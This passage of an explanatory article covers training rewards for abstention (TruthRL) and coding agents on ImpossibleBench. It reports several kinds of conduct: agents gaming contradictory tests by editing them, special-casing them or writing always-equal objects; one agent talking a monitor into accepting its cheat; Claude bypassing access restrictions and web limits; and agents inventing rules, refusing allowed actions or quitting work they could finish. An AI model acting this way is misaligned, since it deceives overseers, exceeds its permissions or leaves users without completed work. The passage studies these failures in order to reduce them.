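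| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Before this training, the model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong.

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the rule predicts. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 should remove answers that are right between 50% and 75% of the time. The share of questions answered fell by 9.7 percentage points, and correct answers made up 6.1 of those points, or 63%. Between thresholds of 0 and 0.25, correct answers made up 17% of the fall, within the predicted range of 0% to 25%. Between 0.25 and 0.5, they made up only 13%, where the rule predicts at least 25%. These figures compare separately trained models, so they are only a rough check and would not necessarily match the predictions closely.

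Wei and colleagues conclude that scoring abstention at 0 gives the best balance. However, their main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is also what training maximises when abstention scores 0. If each error counted three times as much as a correct answer, the model that received 0.5 for abstaining would score 3.1 and the model that received 0 would score −1.6. The best score for abstaining therefore depends on how harmful errors are.

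Better abstention also meant fewer correct answers. Averaged over four benchmarks, with retrieved documents, the default reward produced 44.4% correct answers and 18.8% wrong ones. The reward that treated abstention as an error produced 52.2% correct and 47.7% wrong. The default reward avoided nearly four wrong answers for each correct one it lost. In another test, without documents, training reduced a Qwen model's correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6% and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%.

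R-Tuning, an earlier method, can make a language model freeze. To compare it with *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if none was correct. On a separate set of maths problems, the resulting model abstained 91.3% of the time and solved 2.4%, while the original model solved 83.0%. The model trained with the default *TruthRL* reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

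They also tried giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. Adding this to the default reward made the CRAG results slightly worse. They think this happened because what the model could answer changed during training, while the list of failed questions stayed the same.

### Tasks with no honest solution

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Its designers often check its work with unit tests, which are short programs that compare the code's output with the expected result. An agent that cheats to pass the tests may still receive the full reward, while one that honestly reports that the task is impossible gets the same score as for any other failure.

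In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took problems from two coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, one function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test expects 3. They told the agents to follow the written instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

SWE-bench uses bugs from real software projects. On altered versions of its tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On simpler, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or an object that compared as equal to anything.

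Two of the models cheated much less when they were allowed to give up. In the main experiment, agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns and were told whenever a submission failed. Zhong and colleagues then let them submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of these tasks, improved much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell slightly.

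The wording of the instructions also affected cheating. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but with the same instruction o3's rate was still 33%. The experiments involved no training, so they show how existing models respond to permission to stop, not what a model would learn if its training reward penalised giving up.

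Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also reduced their ability to solve the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and stopped the agents from editing them, though the agents could still write code tailored to a particular test.

In training, a designer could also penalise cheating, but the penalty would have to allow for cheats that go unnoticed. Suppose a pass scores 1, a detected cheat scores −*k*, giving up scores −*a*, and a monitor detects cheating with probability *q*. Giving up is then better than cheating when

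*k* > (1 − *q* + *a*)/*q*.

Zhong and colleagues' language-model monitors caught between 42% and 65% of cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. At a 42% detection rate, the penalty *k* for detected cheating has to be above about 1.4 to deter cheating if giving up scores 0, and above about 3.8 if giving up scores −1. An agent could also learn to hide its cheating better. In one case, an agent justified its code as preserving compatibility with older versions, and the monitor accepted this.

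A figure from 2026 suggests that the problem persists in later models. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, longform.social's summary of Anthropic's document, reports that Opus 4.7 cheated on 45% of impossible coding tasks, the same rate as Opus 4.6. A prompt warning Opus 4.7 against cheating reduced its rate to 12.5%. The tasks may differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the rates are not directly comparable.

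Agents can also work around limits outside such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web access. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. They are not evidence that an inaction penalty caused the behaviour.

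### Giving up too early

An agent that is allowed to stop may do so even when it could finish the work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, often stopped too soon in the company's tests, according to the Russian trade-press report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). In open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, it stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated coding tests of medium and high difficulty, it left achievable work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

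Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic representative, said that during long sessions Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses actions it is allowed to take. He suggested that this might explain users' complaints about unfinished tasks. Anthropic had also seen the behaviour in its own work, including with Opus 5.5, which lacked the latest training changes. Further tests showed that changing the instructions and the software around the model could reduce early stopping, so a designer can try those changes before adding a penalty for giving up.

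A tester can check whether such a change has gone too far by mixing solvable and impossible tasks and recording how often the agent gives up on each. If an agent gives up on 90% of the impossible tasks and 2% of the solvable ones, it is telling them apart fairly well. If it gives up on 90% of both, its low cheating rate is no achievement, because it rarely attempts a task at all.
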